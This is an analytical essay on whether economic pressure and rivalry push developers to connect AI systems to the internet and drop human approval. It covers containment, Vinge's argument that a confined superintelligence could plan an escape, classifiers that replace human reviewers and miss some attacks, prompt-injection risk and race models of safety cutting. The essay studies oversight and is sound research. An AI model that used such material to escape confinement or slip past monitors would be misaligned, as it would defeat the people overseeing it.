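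The table also contains some evidence against the prediction. The weakest model gained the most from tools and the strongest gained the least, perhaps because a better model already knows more of what it would otherwise look up. If that pattern holds, isolation will reduce performance on questions of this kind by less as models improve, whereas Sotala expected the pressure to release AI systems to grow as they became more general. But three models from two companies aren't enough to establish a pattern, especially since DeepSeek didn't specify which tools it used.

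Exams also overstate how useful an isolated AI is, because it can still answer questions. According to the summary of its results, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether it can operate ordinary computer programs. A model that can only exchange text with a person can't sensibly attempt either test. For such work, the strong form of the claim is nearly right, because isolation removes almost all of the model's value.

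Some published comparisons make the benefit of tools look larger than the evidence supports. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a test built from real-world documents, and that Python tools raised the result to 87.6%. According to the summary on Hacker News, however, the lower figure is a strict pass rate and the higher one is Mythos 5's average share of the grading criteria met, so the difference between them doesn't measure what tools add. Python also doesn't need a network connection, so a contained model could still get much of any real gain.

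### What people used and what they paid for

Benchmarks don't show how often ordinary users need a tool, and no developer seems to have published the share of conversations that involve one. The nearest evidence is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which covers use up to July 2025. By then about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the product. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. An isolated model can do a lot of that, including most writing. It does badly when someone wants today's news or the current price of a flight, but "seeking information" also includes questions whose answers haven't changed for years. The categories suggest that a large part of ChatGPT's value never depended on connecting the model to outside systems, but they don't show how large that part is.

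Some channels were also worth much more than others. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI announced plugins, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he used the browsing and code tools every day but hadn't found a plugin from another company that he kept using. He was commenting on Altman's remark that plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that too few customers wanted them. Willison liked the writer Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, which is easier than asking a chatbot.

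These plugins could act in outside services, so a believer in containment would have worried about them most. The weak form doesn't imply that each new channel adds much value. In 2023, letting a chatbot read the web and run code was useful straight away, but letting it order groceries mostly wasn't, perhaps because the models were still bad at it. OpenAI and Meta evidently expected more demand by 2026, when they launched agents that could shop and send email.

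Prices also suggest that customers value an AI with internet access. For much of 2023 and 2024, only paying users could have ChatGPT search the web. OpenAI at first offered Operator, which could use websites, only to its $200-a-month subscribers, so it clearly believed that some people would pay a lot for such an AI. But OpenAI never sold internet access separately. A Plus subscription also included a better model, and Operator's high price may reflect the cost of running an agent as much as its value to customers. OpenAI later stopped charging for web search, which suggests that it came to see search as part of the basic product.

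### The cost in OpenAI's own words

When OpenAI launched the code interpreter in March 2023, it wrote that cutting the sandbox off from the internet limited what the tool could do but was "the right initial tradeoff".

That is better evidence for the weak form than a benchmark score, because it comes from the company that had to choose, at the time it chose. The usefulness argument was right about the incentive on this occasion, but OpenAI kept the channel closed anyway and accepted a less useful product. The word "initial" suggests that it expected to reconsider. It could also wait because it had another way to connect its models to the outside world, third-party plugins, which it described as "safety-first" in its next sentence.

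In the same announcement, OpenAI cited its own working paper, which forecast that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than those without. OpenAI was launching tools that day, so the forecast is mainly evidence of what the company believed. A company that believes this will see each outside connection it denies its model as lost business.

OpenAI also argued that connecting ChatGPT to the web could make it safer in one respect. When it cites web pages, users can check its answers, which may stop them from relying on it too much. The company's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* still recommends search and code tools for accuracy. This benefit is missing from the four-step argument, in which closing a channel makes a model safer but less useful. If a model makes things up, closing the channel can reduce both its safety and its usefulness.

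### Whether anyone weighed a serious danger

The usefulness lost through isolation may not explain much about why developers connected their systems. Perhaps they thought the systems were harmless. If so, even a tiny gain in usefulness would have been reason enough, and nobody weighed that gain against a serious danger. The record since 2021 would then be weak evidence of what developers will do with an AI that frightens them, which is what the early writers were trying to predict.

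This explanation fits the first few years well, and OpenAI gave it for WebGPT. It fits less well by 2025, when OpenAI gave Codex users the option of internet access despite its own warning about prompt injection. OpenAI knew that internet access was dangerous and offered it because customers wanted it. Still, businesses take security risks of this kind all the time, and the customer decided whether to take this one.

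The 2026 models are a harder test because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could say it knew its models were harmless when it released them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks met OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold. OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations first and was due to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". It said recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, but it still released the models.

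However, "low" still describes a small risk, and both companies had safeguards other than isolation. Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, runs with classifiers, separate programs that block certain requests. They blocked the tasks in at least one programming benchmark, so they also make the system somewhat less useful, but losing the web would affect most customers much more. A developer that sees a real danger may therefore keep its system connected because it thinks it has found a less restrictive protection, which is different from ignoring the danger for profit.

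The two explanations imply different timing. If developers connect systems because they judge them harmless, they would open channels after reassuring test results and close some when results get worse. If they connect systems because doing so makes them more useful, they would open channels when customers ask and change little after a worse risk assessment. Anthropic's change in its risk assessment from "very low" to "low" could be a test case, although such a small step might not justify closing any channels under either explanation.

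Internal documents would be better evidence still. A company that had weighed the matter would have estimated how much revenue it would lose by selling an isolated version and how much danger isolation would remove. If it connected the system despite estimating that isolation would remove a lot of danger, the usefulness argument would have passed its intended test. OpenAI's remark about the code sandbox is the closest public example, but it contains no numbers.

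## Whether AI that acts would displace AI that only advises

An AI can have web access and still leave every decision to a person. It might read its user's email, work out the best reply and then wait for the user to press "send". The drawbacks of isolation help explain why developers connected their systems, but not why anyone would let those systems act on their own. Karnofsky thought people would normally keep making the final decision. Yudkowsky thought most software already acted without waiting for one, and Gwern thought that anyone who insisted on making each decision would lose to someone who didn't.

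### Karnofsky's proposal

The earliest version of the tool idea comes from May 2011, when Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, discussed AI risk by phone and then by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky argued that anyone who could program a computer to calculate the results of different actions could also program it to report those results and stop there. It wouldn't need to rewrite its own code. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight, once programmers had written down the procedure, and he thought they could overtake people at prediction in the same way. His two-line sketch of the program computed a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, then printed it.

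Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because someone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried out the answer. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be dangerous, but worried more about a person using it to gain power. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, "something that is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

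He was wrong about the temptation, since Google had announced seven months earlier that it was testing self-driving cars. He was also wrong about the difficulty, at least for language models. A basic AI agent is very close to Tallinn's master program. It is a loop that prompts a model for the next action, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into use. Of these, 17 had built their own software around the model, partly because the core loop is so simple.

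In 2012 Karnofsky also claimed, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that practically all existing software could run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM program that answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead list its best candidate answers with a score for each. He thought, without much confidence, that intelligence by its nature consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If so, a programmer could leave out the step that carries out an action.

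Even if that is true, customers might not want the last step left out. One reader replied, "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." The reader argued that computers were already better than people at many things, from flying planes to trading shares, so people would entrust more and more to them.

### The price of asking a person

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply dealt mostly with the hidden dangers of a machine that plans, rather than with whether AI that acts would displace it. He argued that Karnofsky's short program hid the hard parts inside a few function names, such as the one that explains a plan to the user. If a planning system proposes a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, people can approve the sequence, but they may have no way to check that the protein will fold as promised.

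Yudkowsky makes the economic argument in a single paragraph, answering Karnofsky's examples of software that makes suggestions with examples of machines that simply act. Computers reallocate their memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval. Factories use robots rather than giving workers bracelets with blinking lights to direct their movements. He argues that people overestimate how much software asks for their input because that is the software they notice. In his view, human advice is mostly worth its cost only where a person can do something the machine still can't.

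This trade-off can be written as an inequality. Reviewing an action is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss prevented and c is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose that one action in a thousand would do $1,000 of damage and that each review costs 50 cents. A reviewer who catches every harmful action saves an average of $1 per review, so the reviews pay for themselves. A reviewer who catches one in seven saves only 14 cents, and the company would be better off without the reviews.

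Yudkowsky's examples mostly involve decisions that are too small or too fast for a person to bother with. They show that approval isn't the default for software in general, but they are weaker evidence about actions like emailing a customer or deleting a database, where the loss L is large. L includes only the losses the owner cares about, so a company may rationally drop a review that mainly protects other people.

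### Amdahl's law and the slow human

Gwern's essay of 2016 turned this into a prediction about competition. Its economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the fraction of the original time that human review takes, and let the machine's part become s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

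1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/h. If review takes up half of the total time now, the process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, and if review takes up a tenth, the limit is ten times as fast.

| Speed-up of the machine's part | Overall speed-up if review stays (h = 0.5) | Further gain from dropping review (h = 0.5) | Overall speed-up if review stays (h = 0.1) | Further gain from dropping review (h = 0.1) |
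|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 2× | 1× | 1.1× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 11× | 5.3× | 2.1× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 101× | 9.2× | 12× |
| Unlimited | 2× | Unlimited | 10× | Unlimited |

The columns for dropping review matter most to the prediction. Suppose a task takes an hour, including six minutes of review. Removing the review today would save six minutes, which may not be worth the risk. Once the machine does its part 100 times faster, that part takes 32 seconds and the review still takes six minutes, so a competitor without the review finishes about 12 times sooner. The machine's improvement has made the pressure to remove the reviewer much stronger, even though the reviewer is as fast and careful as before.

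Gwern's own example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. If a trading firm's staff account for half the delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, which he called a crippling disadvantage. He therefore wasn't surprised that Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, when its trading software malfunctioned. No firm in that business could involve many people in its trading and stay profitable, so people had trouble stepping in when something went wrong.

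But trading is an extreme case. Amdahl's law limits how quickly one task can finish, but most businesses can have several people review different tasks at once, or let finished work wait until morning. Among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. The interviewed teams said agents working at this pace were still about ten times faster than people, and 15 of the 20 systems didn't need to respond while someone waited. For these companies, the reviewer's wages probably matter more than the delay. A company can also reduce h without bringing it to zero, for example by checking one result in twenty.

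A reviewer can also make the result worse. Gwern gives the history of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly chose between moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern also notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents. That is weaker evidence, because accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. People who only supervise also lose the skill needed to notice mistakes, as drivers do when they always follow a satnav.

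Gwern's last economic point is that customers want a result more than advice on how to get it. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, preferably without driving. He therefore expected agents to win "unless they're considerably worse". OpenAI's first web agent was considerably worse for many purposes, and its users could spend longer supervising a task than doing it themselves. Gwern also conceded that "legal regulation" and "fears of tail risks" (rare disasters) might hold agents back, so he was predicting a constant pressure towards agents that other pressures could outweigh.

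### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern thought the other half of his essay mattered more. It argues that agents will also be better than tools at learning and at answering questions, so that even a buyer who only wants advice should prefer one. By agency he means the ability to choose, and a system can make choices at several levels:

- While it answers a question, it can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and whether to consult a database.
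- During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how large a correction to make after each one.
- When it needs more data, it can ask for the examples that would teach it the most.
- One system can choose the settings or the whole design of another.
- In the outside world, it can try something and learn from what happens.

A system that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need about 1,000 tests. If it chooses each temperature after seeing the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in about 10 tests, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. In general, random testing needs on the order of 1/ε examples to reach an error of ε, while well-chosen tests need only about log(1/ε).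 Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and real problems rarely allow such a large reduction.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action except to communicate, so it can do anything a tool can do.

Gwern states that his proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and is in use for long enough to make up for any losses from experimenting. The proof also ignores the drawbacks of merely being able to act. An agent with access to email is a target for prompt injection, and its owner has to test and insure it, even if it hardly ever sends anything. The proof also doesn't show that agents are strictly better. Gwern admits that a reader could accept every step and still think that agents and AIs that only advise are equally intelligent.

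A larger difficulty is that most of the choices on his list don't require anyone to give up control. A language model that chooses which words of a question to focus on has agency in Gwern's sense, even if it is confined to a text box and a person approves every action. His example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, but it played those games inside a computer. The intelligence argument is therefore a good reason to build systems that choose, and a fairly good reason to give them search and code tools, but a much weaker reason to let them send emails without a person's approval.

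### Prediction, services and chatbots that didn't act

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed the half of the argument about intelligence in the early chatbot years. He accepted that agents would be useful, that people would build them and that humans needn't always be in the loop, and he didn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. But he thought the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence was to train a very large model to predict static data. For GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, 99.9% of the training computation went into predicting the next word. A light "adapter" then made it into a chatbot, and other adapters might make it into an agent.

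The agents of 2025 fit this picture quite well. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models exactly as the developer supplied them and turned them into agents using written instructions and surrounding software. Only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for its own task. But the companies that supply the models have used far more reinforcement learning since late 2024, so Barak's 99.9% is probably out of date. Still, the general-purpose predictor came first, which a reader of Gwern's essay wouldn't have expected.

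Drexler, whom Vinge had named as a dissenter in 1993, proposed another alternative to the all-purpose agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which many AI services each do a bounded task, such as translation, engineering design or the development of new services. Agents would be one class of product, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves". He argued that human oversight adds value to design work, because the customer's wishes are part of the design problem, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

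Drexler's distinction between participating in a process and guiding or monitoring it also answers part of the Amdahl argument. A person who approves every step slows the process down, but someone who sets the goal and watches from outside needn't. Drexler makes this point about basic AI research and treats applications that act in the world as a separate problem.

Drexler's record is mixed. He didn't expect general ability to arrive as single language models that can translate, write code and book flights, and he acknowledged around 2023 that the technology had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. But as he expected, companies mostly sell those models as services that carry out a task somebody has set.

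The forum participant who in about 2023 judged both sides wrong had expected that a system would need agency to become so generally capable, and was surprised that chatbots did not. This counts against what Gwern's essay argued about intelligence more than what it argued about economics. Another participant, in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, credited Karnofsky with anticipating something like generative AI but thought Gwern was ultimately winning, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could to make money. The judgement that Gwern was winning has held up better, since by 2026 the best systems were no longer "basically autocomplete".

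### A tool economy and an agent economy

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, put numbers on the difference for the research organisation RAND. The report compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI can do their jobs by itself and multiply. Output in the two worlds is

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

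Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × N))^(1 − α)

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, and α, which is 0.35, measures the importance of capital. N is the number of AI workers, and ω is how many people each one is worth, from 1 to 10. N grows as the economy invests in computing hardware, but L can grow only with the population. Similarly, for research in Tool World, a researcher with AI assistance counts as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers. In Agent World, AI systems join the research workforce, and each is worth at least one person.

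Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World ended up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raised that average. An economy growing at the median rate of 4.6% for 20 years would be only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grew slightly faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

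Sytsma finds it unsurprising that Agent World usually comes out ahead, since the model ties Tool World, but not Agent World, to human population growth. The model also assumes that the safety problems are solved and that the transition costs nothing. Under these assumptions, staying with tools would have to bring other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth.

The simulations don't really test Karnofsky's proposal. His tool was a general intelligence that displayed its plans, while the AI in Tool World is a collection of narrow systems that never becomes generally intelligent. Some of the gap between the two economies therefore comes from generality rather than from permission to act. A fairer comparison would give both worlds the same AI and make people approve its actions in one of them. The result is also better evidence for why a government might want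 agents than for why a developer would drop an approval step, because no company collects the whole economy's gains.

### How often people still approve each step

Coding agents provide the best measurements of how people choose between approving an AI's actions and letting it act on its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API, the service through which other companies use its models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. People who dislike supervising every command may also use the product most, which could explain some of the rise.

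Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a person's instruction and the moment Claude stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. In military terms, these programmers chose to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

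Most of this independent work was brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

Customers who built their own agents on the API appeared to keep more control. About 73% of the actions seemed to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The share with human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. These figures are rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers reviewed the results later.

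Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would by default no longer ask a person to approve each action. Instead, a classifier checks the actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the same default to most of its Claude apps.

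Its reason was that approval had become a habit. Users accepted 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with the checks switched off. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time.

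That is roughly the one-in-seven reviewer in the example above. If programmers are as inattentive with their own work, approving each step slows the work and brings little benefit, as Yudkowsky said of human advice in general. But programmers may be more careful than the testers, who had nothing to lose in an artificial environment. Anthropic was also testing its own classifier, and it benefits when customers leave its agents running longer. It reports that users of auto mode on business plans completed about 25% more code contributions, but more productive programmers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode.

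None of the writers in the 2012 dispute said much about this outcome, in which a second AI approves the steps. In terms of Amdahl's law, the classifier cuts h to almost nothing but keeps the check. The claim that people would stop approving each step has come true for Claude Code. Whether control has weakened depends on how well the classifier checks those steps compared with a tired programmer. In tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

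### Where people still direct and review

Programmers are unusual customers, and other businesses have given agents less freedom. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues held the 20 interviews and surveyed people responsible for 86 deployed systems. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Only 31 respondents answered a question about evaluation, and about 74% of them relied on people to check results. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. An agent that handles insurance approvals, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical need, then identifies risks.

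Some of these "agents" are tools in Karnofsky's sense. One diagnoses faults in live computer systems and recommends a fix, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. Another can read a company's systems but not change them, and writes bug reports for the staff. This evidence suggests that many offices still used AI the way he expected by default, with AI advising and people deciding, long after AI that could act was available.

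The products on sale vary more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and rated their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. Perplexity's browser, Comet, worked by itself once given a task, while ChatGPT agent needed approval for sensitive steps such as paying. Six business platforms let customers build agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody involved while they run. The index can't show how common such autonomy is, because it excluded products with too little of it. It also relied on public documents and didn't test the products.

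Companies that limited their agents mostly did so because the agents were unreliable. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study described errors that multiplied as tasks became more complex, and results that only an expert could judge. Such agents fit Gwern's exception for agents that are "considerably worse", which implies that companies will loosen the limits as the models improve. Pan and colleagues think that human review could instead last as a deliberate part of the design. Much of the data predates the models of 2026. Repeating the survey with those models would help to decide between the two predictions, but no repeat seems to have appeared.

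People who no longer approve each step still make larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro let agents work unattended (overnight, in Nuro's case) and have engineers review the finished code. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewing a plan at the start and the product at the end takes much less effort than approving a hundred commands in between, and it uses people's judgement where it matters most.

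## Whether rivalry forces developers to lift restrictions

The argument from rivalry is that a developer that would rather wait will still connect its AI to the outside world, or stop requiring a person's approval, because it expects to lose customers to a competitor that won't wait. If this is right, a developer's own caution won't protect a restriction for long. The programmers who switched off Claude Code's approval requests are not a clear example, because they did it to save time and might have done the same if Anthropic had no competitors.

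A list of product launches can't show whether usefulness or rivalry led to them, because either would lead to the same launches. Changes that a company made to its safety reviews just after a rival acted are better evidence.

### Where competition enters Vinge's essay

Vinge's 1993 essay is an early source for the idea that competition defeats safety measures. Vinge applied the idea to bans and built-in rules, but argued against physical confinement on other grounds. If governments banned superhuman machines, he argued, somebody else would get them first, even if every government were terrified of the result, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

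His case against confinement rests on the prisoner's speed of thought, since it could spend five years planning an escape in under three minutes of its jailers' time. That speed would be just as much of a problem for a single laboratory with no rivals or customers, whose staff wanted only to keep the AI confined.

Sotala and Yampolskiy spelled out the prediction that competition would lead developers to release a confined AI. It naturally extends the argument Vinge made two decades earlier, since a confined machine is also less useful than a free one, so it is easy to credit him with both.

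The nearest modern equivalent of Vinge's built-in rules is training a model to refuse some requests or to ask before it acts. Leading developers still do both. This is evidence against Vinge only if the rules are "strict enough to be effective", because his claim was limited to rules of that kind. A defender of Vinge can always reply that any rule that survives on the market wasn't strict enough, which makes this part of his argument hard to refute.

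### Sotala's version

Sotala began with businesses that use AI. He argued that if your competitors let AIs run their companies and you don't, they will probably outcompete you, so you will want AIs that are smarter than theirs and better able to act on their own. On this account, much of the pressure on developers comes from customers who face competition themselves.

He expected the risk of a malfunction to restrain major established companies, which would give startups a reason to try to beat them with autonomous AI. He cited Knight Capital's trading losses as a sign that some companies will take the risk when the potential profit is large enough. Military systems can leave even less room for caution. Some missile defences already gave operators only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

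Sotala treated confidence in an AI's safety as a separate reason for releasing it. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala's 2018 summary of a later paper, divides this into confidence that the AI isn't capable enough to be dangerous and confidence that it has good values. A developer that releases its AI for either reason does so because it wants to, not because rivalry forces it to.

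His account makes four testable predictions: the pressure will appear while AI is still narrow, fear of malfunctions will hold established firms back, startups will move first, and some developers will release systems because they trust them.

### A race with numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

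A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

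- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ.
- It becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.

The teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. That happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives a number above 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

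| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a leader can see when a rival is close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore has only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. Teams that don't know anyone's capability have to choose one safety level for every situation, and that level is safer on average.

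Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. If μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Competition does not always destroy safety in this model, although people sometimes cite models like it as proof that it must. One cell in the table is 0%, because two teams that would hate to lose still take every precaution when skimping gains them too little. The model fits containment only loosely, with s standing for how tightly a developer restricts its AI. It has one race with one prize, while a company that comes second in a market can still earn a lot of money. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, whereas a real company may win customers by having an agent that doesn't leak their passwords.

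Two newer models suggest that a developer's expectations of its rivals can decide the outcome. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms could settle into either racing or holding back. Faster safety research favours holding back, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race.

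*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game simple enough to work through by hand. Two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe developer loses everything with probability p.

| Your choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

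When p is 0.6, each developer does best by copying its rival. Against a safe rival, being safe is worth 59 and being unsafe 49. Against an unsafe rival, being safe is worth 5.4 and being unsafe 27. Both developers end up unsafe when p is below about 0.515, and both end up safe when it is above about 0.921. These thresholds depend on payoffs that the researchers chose, so they are not estimates for real companies. The more useful result is that, between the thresholds, a developer that would stay safe alongside a safe rival becomes unsafe if it expects the rival to be unsafe, which is the situation the argument from rivalry describes.

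### Bing Chat and Google's response

The best-documented test began when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a chatbot that could compete with it, LaMDA, but had offered it to only a few people. According to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted in January 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, a panel of executives that reviews new technology met to discuss Google's AI plans. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. That left Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, to persuade the panel to drop its usual caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms.

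On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being first. Bing Chat had access to live search results, so the public could use an OpenAI model that read the web 44 days before ChatGPT got a browser. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, but according to TechCentral it was opening Bard only to "trusted testers" at that point. It released Bard to the public in March, about six weeks after Bing Chat.

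Microsoft doesn't seem to have wanted to wait. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023). TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* relays a Wall Street Journal account that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to slow down. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream* quotes Nadella's later explanation that Microsoft had held the system back until it had built a "safety harness", but could not do all of the alignment work in a laboratory. If either company wanted a slower launch, it was OpenAI, and its partner, not a competitor, overruled it.

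Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reproduces part of another New York Times report, which quotes an email by the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace. Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems that the company could fix later, and argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. He wrote this in March 2023, after the Bing launch, so the email can't have caused the decision to launch, but it shows a senior employee arguing almost entirely from rivalry.

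Google fits the argument much better. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers, describes how Google's leaders became more willing to take risks in December 2022. They decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. The head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, told reviewers that a product might need to reach only 80 or 85% on fairness, rather than 99%, though some categories, such as child safety, still required 100%. In February 2023, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people saw, and asked the company not to launch it.

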